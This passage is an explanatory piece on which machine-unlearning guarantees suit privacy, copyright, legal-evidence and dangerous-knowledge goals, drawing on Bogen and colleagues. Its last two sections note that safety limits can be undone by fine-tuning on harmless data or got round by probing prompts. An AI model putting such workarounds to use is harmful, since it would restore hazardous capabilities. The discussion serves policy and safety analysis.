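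### Which guarantee suits which aim

The retrained model is usually the right reference for deleting personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy if the problem is that someone didn't consent to the use of their data. Inferences about that person may also be acceptable if they come from data that others agreed to share.

The choice between the parameter-level and the output-level guarantee depends on who can read the weights. Golatkar and colleagues point out that many weight settings give the same outputs, which is a good reason not to judge unlearning by the distance between weights. But this isn't an argument against using a retrained model as the reference, since they still compared their models with retrained ones.

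Some privacy rules concern outputs. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court that required Google to keep certain information out of search results in the EU, but not necessarily to delete it from storage. California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal when a company uses it to build a profile of someone. Output control suits such rules better than retraining does, because a model retrained without a person's records can still be used to infer things about them.

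Copyright disputes can concern the use of a work in training or the similarity of an output to it. A guarantee that the unlearned model is statistically close to one retrained without the work addresses the work's influence on the model. Output control addresses similarity, but United States law has no formula for "substantial similarity" that a company could use as a grading function, and whether a copy is fair use can depend on its purpose, such as parody.

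A retrained model might also be used in court as evidence of whether an artist's work caused a model to produce a particular picture. Bogen and colleagues warn that getting the same picture after retraining without the work doesn't rule the work out as the cause, because the remaining data may include copies or imitations of it. They also caution against treating a different picture as proof that the work was the cause, since two training runs on the same data can give different outputs. Comparing many runs would help account for this variation, but not for copies or imitations in the data.

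For dangerous knowledge, it is often hard to define the retrained model to compare against. A model may be able to work out the formula of a toxic molecule from ordinary school chemistry, and removing all school chemistry from the training data would make the model much less useful. Users can also supply missing information in the prompt. Controlling outputs addresses the aim of preventing harmful answers more directly, but a low average rate of harmful answers gives little protection against someone who searches for a question that produces one.

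If the developer releases the weights, the limit would also have to hold after other people fine-tune the model. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which further training on unrelated, harmless information restored a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards. Even a reliable limit on dangerous answers wouldn't stop a user who already has most of a recipe and needs only one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction.
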